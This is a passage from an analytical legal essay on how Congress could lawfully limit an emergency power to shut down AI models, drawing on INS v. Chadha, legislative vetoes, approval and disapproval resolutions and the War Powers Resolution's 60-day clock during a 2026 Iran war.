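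Thirteen days later the Court affirmed, without an opinion, lower-court rulings against two more vetoes. One let a single chamber block natural gas pricing rules, and the other let both chambers block rules of the Federal Trade Commission. White (1983), in *Process Gas Consumers Group v. Consumer Energy Council*, called the outcome "hardly surprising" after *Chadha*, though he dissented again. Adding the second chamber therefore does not make a vote that leaves out the President lawful. Giving the emergency power to an independent commission would not make it lawful either, since the Federal Trade Commission was such a commission.

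### Officers, boards and committees

Congress also tried to keep control through people it could choose or remove. A 1985 budget law told the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, to work out spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Court rejected this in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) because Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and judging facts and interpreting the statute, as his task required, is executive work. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) quotes the Court's statement that once Congress has passed a law "its participation ends". Congress can then control how officials carry out the law only by passing another one. A bill that let the Comptroller General, or a technical office inside Congress, certify that an AI model had met a trigger would meet the same objection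 if the certificate had legal force.

The next attempt involved two Washington airports, which Congress handed to a regional authority in 1986. Congress also set up a Board of Review, made up of nine of its members, that could veto the authority's decisions. The statute described the nine as serving "in their individual capacities", but the Supreme Court was not persuaded and struck down the board in 1991. Congress then opened the board to people outside Congress, chosen from lists that congressional leaders supplied, and replaced the veto with a right to make recommendations and delay a decision while Congress considered it. In *Hechinger v. Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority* (1994) a federal appeals court struck down this version too. Eight of the nine were still members of Congress, and the power to choose which decisions to delay was enough to make the arrangement unlawful.

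A committee with power to cancel an AI emergency order would be unlawful for the same reasons, and more clearly so than the second airport board, which could only delay decisions. The select and joint committees that Senators Hickenlooper, Van Hollen and Slotkin have proposed could examine the evidence, question the official and have a joint resolution ready for the floor. That might save days, but the committees could not lift the order themselves.

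Two appeals courts in the 1980s upheld one kind of pause, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. A 1984 statute generally stops work on a government contract while the Comptroller General reviews a losing bidder's protest. The pause was short, an outside party triggered it, and the agency could override it for urgent reasons. A similar law could let a company's protest suspend a shutdown order for a few days. But an official facing a real emergency would override the pause almost every time, and so would an official who had misread the evidence, so the pause would offer little protection.

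A public lands statute set a precedent for committees declaring emergencies. It let a congressional committee notify the Interior Secretary of an "emergency situation" and direct him to close land to mineral leasing at once. Shortly before *Chadha*, the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that a court had upheld the provision only by reading it to let the Secretary decide how much land to close and for how long. That reading left the committee with only the power to start the process, and even that power is doubtful after *Chadha*.

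Despite *Chadha*, committees still exercise vetoes that no court would enforce. Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, counted more than two hundred new ones enacted between *Chadha* and October 1992, most requiring agencies to get a committee's approval. Agencies comply because they need the committees' goodwill. In 1984 President Reagan signalled that his administration would ignore such provisions in a spending bill. The House Appropriations Committee then threatened to take away NASA's freedom to exceed its spending ceilings, and NASA's administrator promptly promised in a letter to keep asking for permission.

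A committee could seek a similar promise from the Secretary of Homeland Security about AI orders. The promise would have some value because the department also needs money every year. But the committee could punish a breach only through the next budget, long after a shutdown had taken effect, and a President could overrule the Secretary's promise in the meantime.

### The lawful forms

The simplest lawful requirement is a report. A statute can require an official to tell Congress, by a set deadline, what he found, what he ordered and on what evidence. In *Chadha*, the Court named reporting requirements as a legitimate means of oversight. A report does not block the official's action by itself, but it gives members the facts they need to vote.

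Under report-and-wait, Congress must pass a law to stop the official, and the Court approved this procedure in 1941 and again in *Chadha*. The waiting period is a problem in an AI emergency because a model could finish copying itself to outside servers before the period ends. Statutes usually set these periods in days, but Congress could set them in hours.

A better answer is to require the wait only for orders whose effects cannot be reversed. The Congressional Research Service notes that a statute may allow interim measures during the wait, citing a budget law that lets the President temporarily withhold money while Congress considers cancelling the funding. An AI statute could let an official throttle or suspend a model immediately but require him to report and wait before ordering anything permanent, such as deleting it.

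Some statutes lengthen the waiting period if Congress begins to object. A 2017 law on Russian sanctions makes the President wait 30 days before taking certain actions and extends the wait once both chambers have passed a resolution of disapproval, so that he cannot act while deciding whether to veto it. No court has settled whether such an extension is constitutional, and a fixed period avoids the question. The extension helps Congress use the lawful procedure, which counts in its favour, but it also lets Congress delay an official's action for longer without the President's agreement.

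The remaining forms end in a vote with legal force. A joint resolution of disapproval cancels an action the executive has taken or proposed, while a joint resolution of approval allows the action to begin or continue. Both go to the President, so they satisfy *Chadha*. A statute can add a fast-track procedure to either one. It can also combine them, so that Congress can end an unnecessary waiting period by approving the action early.

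Finally, a sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date, whether or not anyone has used it. For instance, Congress set some Defense Production Act powers to end on 30 September 2026. Default expiry is also automatic, but it applies to each emergency separately. An emergency ends on the seventh day unless Congress extends it, though the official may find a new one later.

Two bills on AI chip exports show how a disapproval vote differs from an approval vote. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress 30 days to block an export of advanced chips to China and certain other countries by joint resolution of disapproval, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance*. The export would go ahead if Congress did nothing. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026)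 reports that the committee approved the bill in January 2026. A bill from Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, would bar exports of advanced chips to China, with narrow exceptions, unless Congress passed a joint resolution approving the particular shipment, according to a summary on congress.wiki. Under that bill, the chips could not be exported if Congress did nothing.

### What each side needs to win

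The next table assumes that every member votes and that the President wants the power to continue. Fifty-one senators have to vote no to defeat an approval because the Vice President would presumably break a tie in the President's favor.

| Form | If Congress passes nothing | Votes needed to stop the President |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The power continues | 290 representatives and 67 senators, to pass a new law over his veto |
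| Report-and-wait | The official may act when the wait ends | The same, before the wait ends |
| Joint resolution of disapproval | The power continues | The same |
| Joint resolution of approval | The power ends or never begins | 218 representatives or 51 senators |
| Sunset clause or default expiry | The power ends | The same, if he asks for an extension |

Suppose that, after a shutdown order, the House opposes the President by 280 votes to 155 and the Senate by 60 to 40. Under a disapproval rule, he vetoes the resolution and keeps his powers, even though nearly two-thirds of the House opposes him. Under an approval rule, the resolution fails in both chambers and his powers end. Now suppose the House supports him by 230 to 205 while the Senate opposes him by 52 to 48. A disapproval resolution fails in the House, so he keeps his powers, while an approval resolution fails in the Senate, so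 he loses them. In both examples, members hold the same opinions under either rule, and only the effect of failing to enact a resolution changes.

The first of these cases resembles what happened in March 2019. POGO's *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha* recounts that a bipartisan majority of senators voted to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency lasted until 2021.

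In the 2026 case on Trump's tariffs, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a power the courts read into a doubtful statute "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve" (quoted in Legal Planet's *INS v Chadha*). The law review article *Delegation Running Ratchet* calls this the retrieval problem and cites the legal scholar Vikram Amar on its cause. A President who has been given the power can veto a bill to take it back.

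Disapproval is slow as well as difficult. If a contested resolution takes a week to pass and the President takes all the time he is allowed before vetoing it, 18 or 19 days go by before either chamber can try to override him. The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June lasted 18 days, so even if Congress had passed a disapproval resolution in the first week, the suspension would have ended by the time either chamber could try to override a late veto. Under default expiry, delay hurts the President instead, so he has good reason to sign an extension the same day.

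Disapproval can work in some situations. A new President may be glad to cancel his predecessor's order. The official who made the finding may belong to an agency that the President does not direct, or the President may decide that a veto would do him too much political harm. The Congressional Research Service lists all of these, and points out that requiring approval has a drawback too, since Congress may agree with an order and still fail to vote on it in time because other business has filled the calendar.

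From 1948, Congress had to approve every suspension of deportation by concurrent resolution. Within a year, the House Judiciary Committee reported that the rule was unworkable for the many thousands of cases it received. In 1952, Congress replaced the rule with the veto later used against Chadha. Krishnamoorthi's bill could create a similar backlog if exporters asked to send many shipments. AI emergencies should be rare enough for Congress to vote on each one if the trigger is narrow and one finding can cover several related orders.

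Approval rules also make Presidents less willing to accept the statute. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution of approval for a President's plan to reorganize the executive branch. Fisher calls this a "negative one-house veto", since either chamber could block a plan by not approving it. The Reagan administration found the procedure so burdensome that it did not ask Congress to renew the reorganization authority when it expired. A President might similarly refuse to sign an AI emergency statute that required congressional approval after a week, or sign it and rely on older powers instead.

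### Is required approval a veto in disguise?

If one chamber can end an emergency power by refusing to approve it, the result looks much like the one-chamber veto that the Court struck down in Chadha. Lawyers have argued about this mainly over the REINS Act, which would stop major new regulations from taking effect until Congress approved them by joint resolution. The bill has passed the House but has never become law.

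Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge and later a Supreme Court justice, asked in *The Legislative Veto after Chadha* (1984) whether the old veto might "reemerge in new legal clothes". He suggested requiring that Congress pass a confirming law, with internal rules that guaranteed a prompt vote.

Defenders of the REINS Act say that it meets *Chadha*. The law professor Jonathan Adler points out that an approval resolution passes both chambers and goes to the President, as the Court required. Jonathan Siegel sets out another defence, that the bill would withdraw agencies' authority to issue major rules and let them only propose such rules. On this view, a chamber that votes a rule down is rejecting a proposal, which Congress often does and which changes nobody's rights.

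Ronald Levin, another law professor, is not convinced. He argues that agencies would still write major rules under the same statutes and procedure as minor ones, and that courts might still review them. In his view, major rules would therefore be real rules, which one chamber could cancel by refusing to approve them. No court has decided the question. The Congressional Research Service thinks the answer may depend on whether Congress is voting on a legal rule or a proposal, which is the same question White raised about the starting point.

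An emergency statute can avoid most of this dispute by granting only temporary power in the first place. If a statute lets an official order a shutdown for as long as the emergency lasts, but cancels the order unless Congress approves it within seven days, a critic can say that a chamber that withholds approval has cut short a power the official already held. The statute could instead let the official order a shutdown for at most seven days and leave Congress free to authorize a longer one by joint resolution. A chamber that withholds approval then takes nothing away, because the official never had the power to extend the shutdown past the seventh day.

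*Chadha* directly supports the second form. A sceptic could fairly call that form a drafting trick, since the company would notice no difference between the two, but *Chadha* is a decision about legal form. The Court listed limits on the duration of a power among the controls Congress may use. It also quoted Madison's 1787 remark that in doubtful cases lawmakers would turn to "limiting the duration of laws as to require renewal instead of repeal".

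The seven-day limit does little if the official can issue the same order again on the eighth day, so the statute has to require a vote before a second order on substantially the same facts.

The drafter also has to deal with older powers. The Commerce Department needed nobody's approval to put export controls on Anthropic's models in June, and a new approval rule would not affect those controls unless the statute amended them. A President whose AI emergency had lapsed could use them immediately. If Congress wants the new procedure to be the only way to order a shutdown, it has to say so and narrow the old statutes at the same time. Leaving an old power in place and adding an approval step to it would revive the objection to the REINS Act in its strongest form.

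### When a court strikes the check

A court that finds part of a statute unconstitutional has to decide whether the rest can survive without it, a question lawyers call severability. In *Chadha*, Congress argued that if its veto was invalid, the Attorney General's authority to suspend deportations had to fall as well. The Court disagreed and left that authority in place, because the immigration statute had a clause preserving the remainder if any provision proved invalid, and the suspension procedure could operate without a veto.

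The Attorney General thus ended up with a power that Congress had repeatedly refused to give him without a check. Justice William Rehnquist, joined by Justice White, objected that Congress would never have wanted that result. But in *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987) the Court again struck down a veto and kept the rest of the statute, and lower courts have generally done the same.

In 1976 Congress gave Presidents a convenient way to declare national emergencies and kept the right to end them by concurrent resolution. *Chadha* likewise removed that right but left Presidents the power to declare emergencies, as Above the Law (2019) pointed out during the border dispute. In 1985 Congress substituted a joint resolution, which a President can veto.

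The main exception was a 1974 statute that let the President delay spending that Congress had approved, unless either chamber objected. In *City of New Haven v. United States* (1987), a federal appeals court concluded that Congress would not have granted this power without the veto, and it struck down both. Drafters of an AI statute can't count on the same outcome, since the decision came shortly before *Alaska Airlines*.

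A drafter can settle the matter in advance with an inseverability clause, which ends the power if a court strikes down the check on it. Under the clause in the airports statute, if a court stopped the Board of Review from acting, the airport authority could no longer take the decisions that needed the board's review. Such a clause is risky for an emergency power. If a company under a shutdown order successfully challenged the voting procedure, the government would lose its power to stop any model, possibly in the middle of the emergency.

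Default expiry deals with this better because the time limit is part of the power itself. If a court struck down all the statute's voting provisions, the official's power would still end after seven days. Congress could extend that period by ordinary law, which would be slower than a fast-track procedure but clearly within its authority. The drafter should still add a sentence making the time limit inseverable from the power and everything else severable.

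Expiry is also easier to enforce. Congress sometimes gives itself the right to sue an official who ignores a statute, but a chamber that sues has to show a concrete injury of its own, and such cases are slow. A company whose order has expired has an obvious injury, and it can switch its model back on and defend itself if the government objects.

### Should the Court bring the veto back?

Some lawyers want the Court to reconsider *Chadha*. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Just Security's *The Court Gutted Congress’s War Power. It’s Time to Give It Back* argued for this. Its author, a lawyer who had worked for the Senate on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, focuses mainly on section 5(c) of that law, under which both chambers can order troops home by concurrent resolution.

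The author argues first from the text. Madison wanted to stop Congress from avoiding the veto by passing a bill under another name, and the author says a concurrent resolution under section 5(c) doesn't do this, because its force comes from a statute that went to the President and was enacted over his veto. The author also argues from practice, since *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014) and later cases gave great weight to long-standing arrangements between the branches, and by 1983 Presidents had been signing legislative vetoes into law for half a century. The third argument concerns war powers. A majority of Congress can authorize a war, but it now takes two-thirds of both chambers to stop one that the President wants to continue. If the Court will not overrule *Chadha*, the author wants it to apply the decision only to powers that Congress has delegated, and not to war, where Congress has its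 own constitutional authority.

That fallback would not help with AI. A power to shut down a company's model would come from a statute, and the author would leave such delegated powers subject to *Chadha*. Powell's narrower ground would help only in part. Weitzman (2021) also supports the ARTICLE ONE Act, a proposal to make national emergencies lapse unless Congress approves them, and argues that the original procedure for ending emergencies could survive a narrower reading of *Chadha* as a political kind of legislative veto. On that reading, a concurrent resolution ending an AI emergency might be lawful, but one that decided whether a single company's order stands looks too much like the House's treatment of Chadha.

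Fully overruling *Chadha* would help, and *Chevron and Chadha* (Postell 2026) gives another reason to consider it. Postell regards *Chadha* and *Chevron*, the 1984 decision that made courts defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, as parts of one effort to move policymaking from Congress to the President. The Court has already abandoned *Chevron*, which shows that the justices will discard a famous precedent from the period, but they might still keep *Chadha*. They replaced deference with stricter reading of statutes by judges, and a strict reader of the Constitution could easily conclude that *Chadha* was right about what its text requires.

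The evidence from practice is also mixed. In *Chadha* the Court noted that eleven Presidents, from Wilson to Reagan, had at some point objected to legislative vetoes. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Lend-Lease Act in 1941 while privately calling its veto "clearly unconstitutional". The Just Security author dismisses most such protests as sporadic and routine, and Presidents did go on signing bills that contained vetoes. Herbert Hoover had even suggested the device, because he wanted authority to reorganize the government and thought Congress would grant it only with a check. But because Presidents kept calling the veto illegal, their acceptance of it is weaker evidence of a settled understanding than the author allows.

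Others doubt that the veto would change much. A writer on emergency powers at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, once blamed *Chadha* for the failure to control national emergencies. He now argues, in the foundation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025), that Congress failed to use the veto effectively even while it was lawful. Writers at Lawfare maintain that Congress has ample tools if it has the will to use them. They give the example of a fund for the President's political allies that the administration dropped after both parties attacked it. On 5 March 2026 the House voted 219 to 212 against a concurrent resolution to end the war in Iran, and overruling *Chadha* would not have changed that result.

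These critics have a point about wars that most members support, but a weaker one about cases like the border emergency, when a majority objected and the President's veto defeated it. A drafter can solve that problem without the Court by making the power expire. Relying on a concurrent resolution instead would be risky, because lower courts have to follow *Chadha* until the justices change it, and they would probably strike down the vote and leave the President with the power. A drafter who hopes the Court will overrule *Chadha* could still include a concurrent resolution as a way to end an emergency early, alongside an expiry date that works without it.

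## Setting a clock: what the War Powers Resolution shows

Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a President who sends troops into a conflict without approval from Congress must withdraw them within 60 days, and the two chambers can order them home sooner by concurrent resolution. Presidents have had more than fifty years to find ways around the deadline. In 2026, both chambers passed such a concurrent resolution for the first time.

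### The sequence in the 1973 law

Without a declaration of war, the President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities or a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. He must also report when he sends troops equipped for combat into a foreign country, or substantially enlarges a combat force already there, but those reports do not start the 60-day clock. The clock starts on the day he reports hostilities or the day that report was due, whichever comes first. Anderson (2026) points out in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that a President who uses the full 48 hours has 62 days from the start of the fighting.

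The president must then withdraw the troops unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation, or extended the deadline by law, or cannot meet because of an attack on the United States. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies in writing that the troops need the time to leave safely.

Weikert (1984), in *Applying Chadha*, calls the deadline a "silent veto" because it takes effect without a vote. Richard Nixon vetoed the bill, objecting that inaction by Congress could strip a President of his constitutional authority, but Congress overrode him in November 1973. Weikert also points out that if the President sends no report, the clock should start on the day one was due, but the law names nobody to decide when that was.

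Under section 5(c), both chambers can pass a concurrent resolution ordering forces out of unauthorized hostilities before the 60 days are up. Because of *Chadha*, most lawyers now think this use of a concurrent resolution is unconstitutional. No court has ruled on section 5(c), however, and the advocacy group Demand Progress argues that it is therefore wrong to call such a resolution merely symbolic.

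Later in 1983 Congress added a second route that avoids the problem. Any senator can now move to take a joint resolution on withdrawal out of committee after ten days, and the Senate can pass it by simple majority. The House never adopted the same rule and has a fast-track procedure only for concurrent resolutions, so opponents of a war tend to push a different measure in each chamber (Anderson 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). A joint resolution from the Senate can sit in a House committee unless the leadership or 218 members want it to move. The President can also veto it, as Donald Trump did with resolutions on Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020.

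Before 2026 the House passed three concurrent resolutions under section 5(c), the older route, but none got out of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Two apparently did not qualify for expedited consideration because they used a verb other than "remove".

### Lebanon, Kosovo and Libya

US Marines went to Lebanon in 1982 as part of a multinational peacekeeping force. Ronald Reagan maintained that peacekeepers were not in hostilities, even in his report to Congress after hostile fire killed two Marines on 29 August 1983. Congress settled the matter with a law, which Reagan signed on 12 October, that set 29 August as the day the reporting duty arose and authorized the Marines to stay for another 18 months. When he signed it, Reagan wrote that he was giving up none of his constitutional authority. Eleven days later a truck bomb killed 241 American service members at their barracks. By the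 end of February 1984 Reagan had moved the Marines to ships offshore, more than a year before the authorization ran out.

Bill Clinton began bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo on 24 March 1999. On 28 April the House rejected a resolution to withdraw, a declaration of war and, on a tie of 213 to 213, a resolution supporting the air campaign. According to the House rules manual on GovInfo, the House had replaced the War Powers Resolution's timetable for the first two measures with a special rule. In May Congress funded the operation, and the administration treated the funding as permission to continue past the law's deadline.

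The 1973 law forbids inferring congressional approval from a spending bill unless the bill expressly authorizes the use of force. Eighteen months after the 78-day bombing ended, the Justice Department answered in an opinion that one Congress cannot dictate how a later Congress gives its approval.

The argument over Libya in 2011 was about the meaning of "hostilities". Barack Obama had reported the air strikes in March, so his 60 days ended on 20 May, but American forces took part in the NATO campaign until the end of October. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) sets out his administration's four reasons for maintaining that they were no longer in hostilities: the mission was limited and mainly supported NATO, American troops were in little danger, the fighting was unlikely to escalate, and the strikes were few and narrowly aimed.

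The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and so did the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which approved legislation stating that the operations were hostilities. On 24 June, the House refused both to authorize the campaign and to restrict its funding.

By this reasoning, a President needs less permission to bomb people who cannot shoot back. The second Trump administration used the argument in November 2025 for strikes on alleged drug boats, saying the boats' crews were too far from the American ships to endanger anyone on them.

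Other Presidents have restarted the clock instead of denying that it applied. During the Tanker War of 1987–88 between American and Iranian forces in the Persian Gulf, Reagan reported each clash separately, and sometimes added that he considered the matter closed. Obama did much the same for several weeks in 2014 with air strikes on the Islamic State, and Joe Biden did so in 2023 and 2024 with strikes on militias in Iraq and Syria. The former State Department lawyer Brian Finucane calls this "salami slicing". Some clashes really are separate, but a President can describe almost any long campaign as a series of short ones.

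### Iran in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | American and Israeli air strikes on Iran begin | 0 |
| 2 March | Trump reports to Congress, which starts the 60 days | 2 |
| 7 April | Trump orders a ceasefire | 38 |
| 13 April | The US Navy begins a blockade | 44 |
| 16 April | House rejects a concurrent resolution, 213–214 | 47 |
| 19 April | US forces fire on an Iranian-flagged ship and seize it | 50 |
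| 30 April | Senate rejects a joint resolution, 47–50 | 61 |
| 1 May | The 60 days end, and Trump tells Congress that hostilities have terminated | 62 |
| 4 May | A new naval operation leads to exchanges of fire | 65 |
| 19 May | Senate votes 50–47 to take a joint resolution out of committee | 80 |
| 3 June | House passes a concurrent resolution, 215–208 | 95 |
| 17 June | The US and Iran reach a memorandum of understanding | 109 |
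| 23 June | Senate passes the House's resolution, 50–48 | 115 |
| 7 July | Hostilities resume | 129 |
| 10 July | Trump notifies Congress of the new hostilities | 132 |
| 23 July | House passes a second resolution, 214–208, and Senate rejects a similar one, 47–49 | 145 |
| About 8 September | The 60 days end again, on the administration's own count | 192 |
| 24 September | Senate rejects another resolution, 49–50 | 208 |

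On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that "the hostilities that began on February 28, 2026, have terminated", on the grounds that the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. The day he sent the letter, he told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, had already told senators that the clock can "pause or stop" in a ceasefire, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026). Democrats replied that a blockade is itself a form of hostilities. The Office of Legal Counsel had long held that a blockade is a "belligerent act", and sailors had used force to maintain this one.

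His argument had a second weakness. Earlier Presidents who treated clashes as separate had filed a report on each one. As Anderson points out, Trump made no public report on the blockade, the seized ship or the fighting in May, although each would have needed one if it had been a new operation.

Roll Call's *Hostilities with Iran terminated, Trump says in war powers letter* (2026) reports that Republicans had defeated six joint resolutions by then. But the deadline began to change votes. Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, switched sides on 30 April because she thought it unlawful to continue the war past 60 days. On 20 May House leaders postponed a vote they seemed likely to lose, and they lost it two weeks later.

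On 23 June four Republican senators voted for the House's resolution and one Democrat voted against it. The resolution would have failed on a tie if the two absent Republicans had voted no.

ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026) reports that the White House said the vote had "no significance" and blamed the absences. The White House also argued that "there are no hostilities from which to remove U.S. forces". The resolution's supporters read it as a ban on restarting the war without authorization. DeCamp's *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution* (2026) reports that the resolution's sponsor, the California Democrat Ro Khanna, planned to press House leaders to enforce it in court.

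Trump did not withdraw the forces, and American strikes resumed two weeks later. Zengerle (2026) reported in *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* that the administration regarded the notice Trump then sent as opening a new 60-day period. POGO's *The War Clock Never Stopped* argues that there had been no lasting end to hostilities, so there was nothing to restart. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026) argue in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* that Trump disregarded constitutional limits on war by defying Congress.

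POGO's reading fits the order of events. The administration treated the fighting as finished when Congress directed an end to it, then treated it as new when it started again.

The House passed a second resolution on 23 July, and the White House pointed out that it would not have the force of law, according to Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026). The new 60 days ran out in September, and Congress still had not authorized the war. The Senate rejected another resolution by a single vote on 24 September, according to The National's *US Senate rejects Democratic-led resolution to curb Trump's Iran war powers* (2026), and rejected one more after the Republicans had lost the midterm elections. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the House to sue the administration, according to Common Dreams. NIAC Action,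 an Iranian-American group, sued on 24 September, asking a court to declare the war unconstitutional (Hurowitz, *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump’s Iran War*, 2026).

The first and heaviest round of strikes was over in 38 days, well inside the limit. A clock that long does not constrain short operations, and it would not have affected the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June. A clock for AI emergency findings has to run out before a shutdown's effects become irreversible.

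### A word the executive can define

Congress left "hostilities" undefined in 1973. The House committee that wrote the bill said it chose the term because "hostilities" was broader than "armed conflict" and covered a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975 the State Department told Congress that it took the term to mean a situation in which units were "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". The committee's reading is better supported, since its members wrote the law and the executive had tried to veto it. But presidents apply the law first, and they have generally used the narrower reading.

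An AI statute would have the same fault if its clock ran from the moment a developer "loses control" of a model, or for as long as a "threat" continued. The statute needs words like these to describe the danger that triggers the power, but the clock can start at the hour an official signs the order. Members of Congress can then work out the deadline without agreeing on anything about the model.

An official could still avoid the clock by phoning the company and asking it to take the model down voluntarily, instead of signing an order. A company that depends on government contracts might well agree. Reagan did something similar when he told Congress about the troops in Lebanon without admitting the fact that would have started the clock. A drafter could let the company start the clock by notifying Congress that it has shut down a model at the government's request. Some companies would be too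 nervous to notify Congress, so officials should have to report such requests as well.

### Lifting an order and issuing it again

Suppose a statute allows a shutdown for seven days without a vote. An official shuts down a model on Monday, lifts the order on Sunday because the danger has passed, and issues a new one the next day, citing a newly discovered fault. If he does this every week for eight weeks, the model is off for 48 of 56 days without a vote in Congress.

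Requiring a vote before a second order on substantially the same facts helps, but the Iran case suggests how an official would try to avoid that vote. Hegseth described the naval operation in May as "separate and distinct" from the war that began in February. An official who wanted to renew a shutdown could usually find a new fact, perhaps a different vulnerability or group of users.

A limit on total days is harder to evade. The statute could allow a model to be shut down for at most seven days in any 90, however many orders the official issues and whatever reasons he gives. It would have to treat later versions of a model as the same model, or a change of version number would reset the count. A second, real emergency could still arrive when no days remain. Congress could reserve an extra day or two for that case, and the official would have to document that the danger is new before using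 them.

Trump treated the hostilities as over while the Navy was still stopping ships under the blockade. An AI official could exploit a similar gap by lifting a shutdown but leaving the model throttled, or closed to most customers, and maintaining that the emergency action had ended. The count should continue while any restriction under the finding remains in force, even a mild one.

### Nothing happens on day 61

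When the 60 days end, the troops still have their orders and funding, and withdrawing them requires a decision by the President who sent them. Reform bills from both parties would define "hostilities", shorten the deadline and automatically cut off funds when it expires, according to Just Security. Congress would probably have to override a veto to enact them.

A company can end a shutdown itself, but it will do so only if it is sure the order has expired. An official might write on the seventh day that the count paused while the company was slow to hand over its logs. If disobeying carries heavy fines, a cautious company will leave the model off and call its lawyers, so the official can extend the shutdown just by claiming that the count paused.

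A drafter can prevent this by requiring every order to state the hour at which it ends, ruling out pauses for any reason, and barring penalties for running the model after that hour. If pauses are banned, a company could use up the seven days by withholding evidence, but separate penalties for withholding evidence would deal with that better than letting the official stop the clock.

### Why the courts have stayed out

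Judges have dismissed every earlier suit to enforce the 60-day limit without deciding whether the President had broken it. In *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982), members of Congress argued that American military advisers in El Salvador had entered hostilities. A federal judge ruled that a court was not equipped to determine whether they had. In *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000), an appeals court held that members who opposed the Kosovo bombing had no standing, meaning no injury of their own that a court could remedy.

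Courts have also asked whether Congress as a whole disagrees with the President. Anderson thinks a concurrent resolution may help even if it binds nobody, because it is good evidence that both chambers object. He relies partly on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court held that Harry Truman could not take over steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Anderson also cites *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*, a 2012 Supreme Court decision that makes it harder for judges to avoid ruling on a clear conflict between a President and a statute. These arguments are reasonable, but the President still restarted the war in the summer of 2026.

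A company held to an expired order has the injury that members of Congress lack, and the judge only has to check whether the deadline has passed. If the statute instead made the deadline depend on whether the danger had continued, the judge would face a question like the one in *Crockett*, with classified evidence and an official warning of catastrophe.

An official who expected to lose could still lift the order on the morning of the hearing, ask the judge to dismiss the case, and issue another order a week later. If the company had a right to compensation for the days it was unlawfully shut down, lifting the order would not end the case, because the company would still have a claim for money.

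### What the law still does

Anderson argues that the War Powers Resolution still constrains presidents, although others call it a dead letter. Presidents bend their legal arguments, and often their operations, to fit it, which he calls "conspicuous compliance". An open breach would make a lawsuit more dangerous and give members of their own party a respectable reason to break with them. Presidents also need money from Congress, especially for a long war.

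There is evidence for each part of this. Trump reported the war within 48 hours, and on 1 May he claimed to have obeyed the law instead of announcing that he would ignore it. Collins gave the deadline as her reason for changing sides. Reagan bargained with Congress over Lebanon. The coalition that failed to override Trump's veto on Yemen later put some limits into annual defense laws, which he accepted because he needed the rest of the bill.

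The law made the war more politically damaging, but it is harder to show that the law restrained the fighting. The ceasefire came more than three weeks before the deadline, and Trump suspended the naval operation in May at the request of foreign diplomats. That month, Anderson expected the legal risk to rise if large-scale fighting resumed. It resumed in July, after both chambers had voted against the war, and a lawsuit followed in September.

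An AI clock could have some of the same benefits. An official who must report within 48 hours has to put his reasons in writing, and a fixed deadline gives members of the President's party a neutral reason to object. But this pressure worked slowly. The Senate first voted against the President on day 80, after opponents in the two chambers had lost nine votes, and a company cannot wait that long for its model.

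### The President's constitutional objection

Nixon objected that the Constitution makes the President commander in chief, so Congress cannot end his authority over troops by doing nothing. Trump has called the 60-day limit "totally unconstitutional", although he did not argue this in his letter of 1 May. The executive branch has not been consistent. In 1980 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Congress may, as a general matter, impose the limit, and in 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it was not challenging the law's constitutionality. The objection to section 5(c) is much stronger, because of *Chadha*.

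Nixon's argument has little force against a seven-day limit on AI shutdown orders, because the limit takes away no power that the Constitution gives the President. The Constitution puts him in command of the armed forces but gives him no similar authority over a private company's computers. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman when he claimed the power to seize private steel mills.

A President might still claim a power of self-defense if a foreign government were using the model in an attack, and some executive branch lawyers have suggested that Congress cannot limit that power at all. To keep this dispute out of ordinary cases, a drafter could apply the clock only to orders against companies and leave military operations to the 1973 law. The statute would have to say that an order to an American company is never a military operation, or the President could avoid the seven-day limit by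 issuing the order through the Defense Department.

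## Forcing a vote: the record of the National Emergencies Act

If shutdown orders need a vote to last longer than seven days, somebody in Congress will usually want to prevent that vote. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets any member of Congress start a vote on ending an emergency, through a procedure copied from the War Powers Resolution. The procedure has worked fairly well in the Senate, but House leaders of both parties have suspended it to avoid votes they did not want.

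### The parts of a fast-track procedure

A measure can fail in Congress without anyone voting against it. A committee can ignore it, leaders can leave it off the schedule, senators can keep debating it, opponents can load it with amendments, and the two chambers can pass separate versions that are never reconciled. A fast-track procedure needs a rule against each of these.

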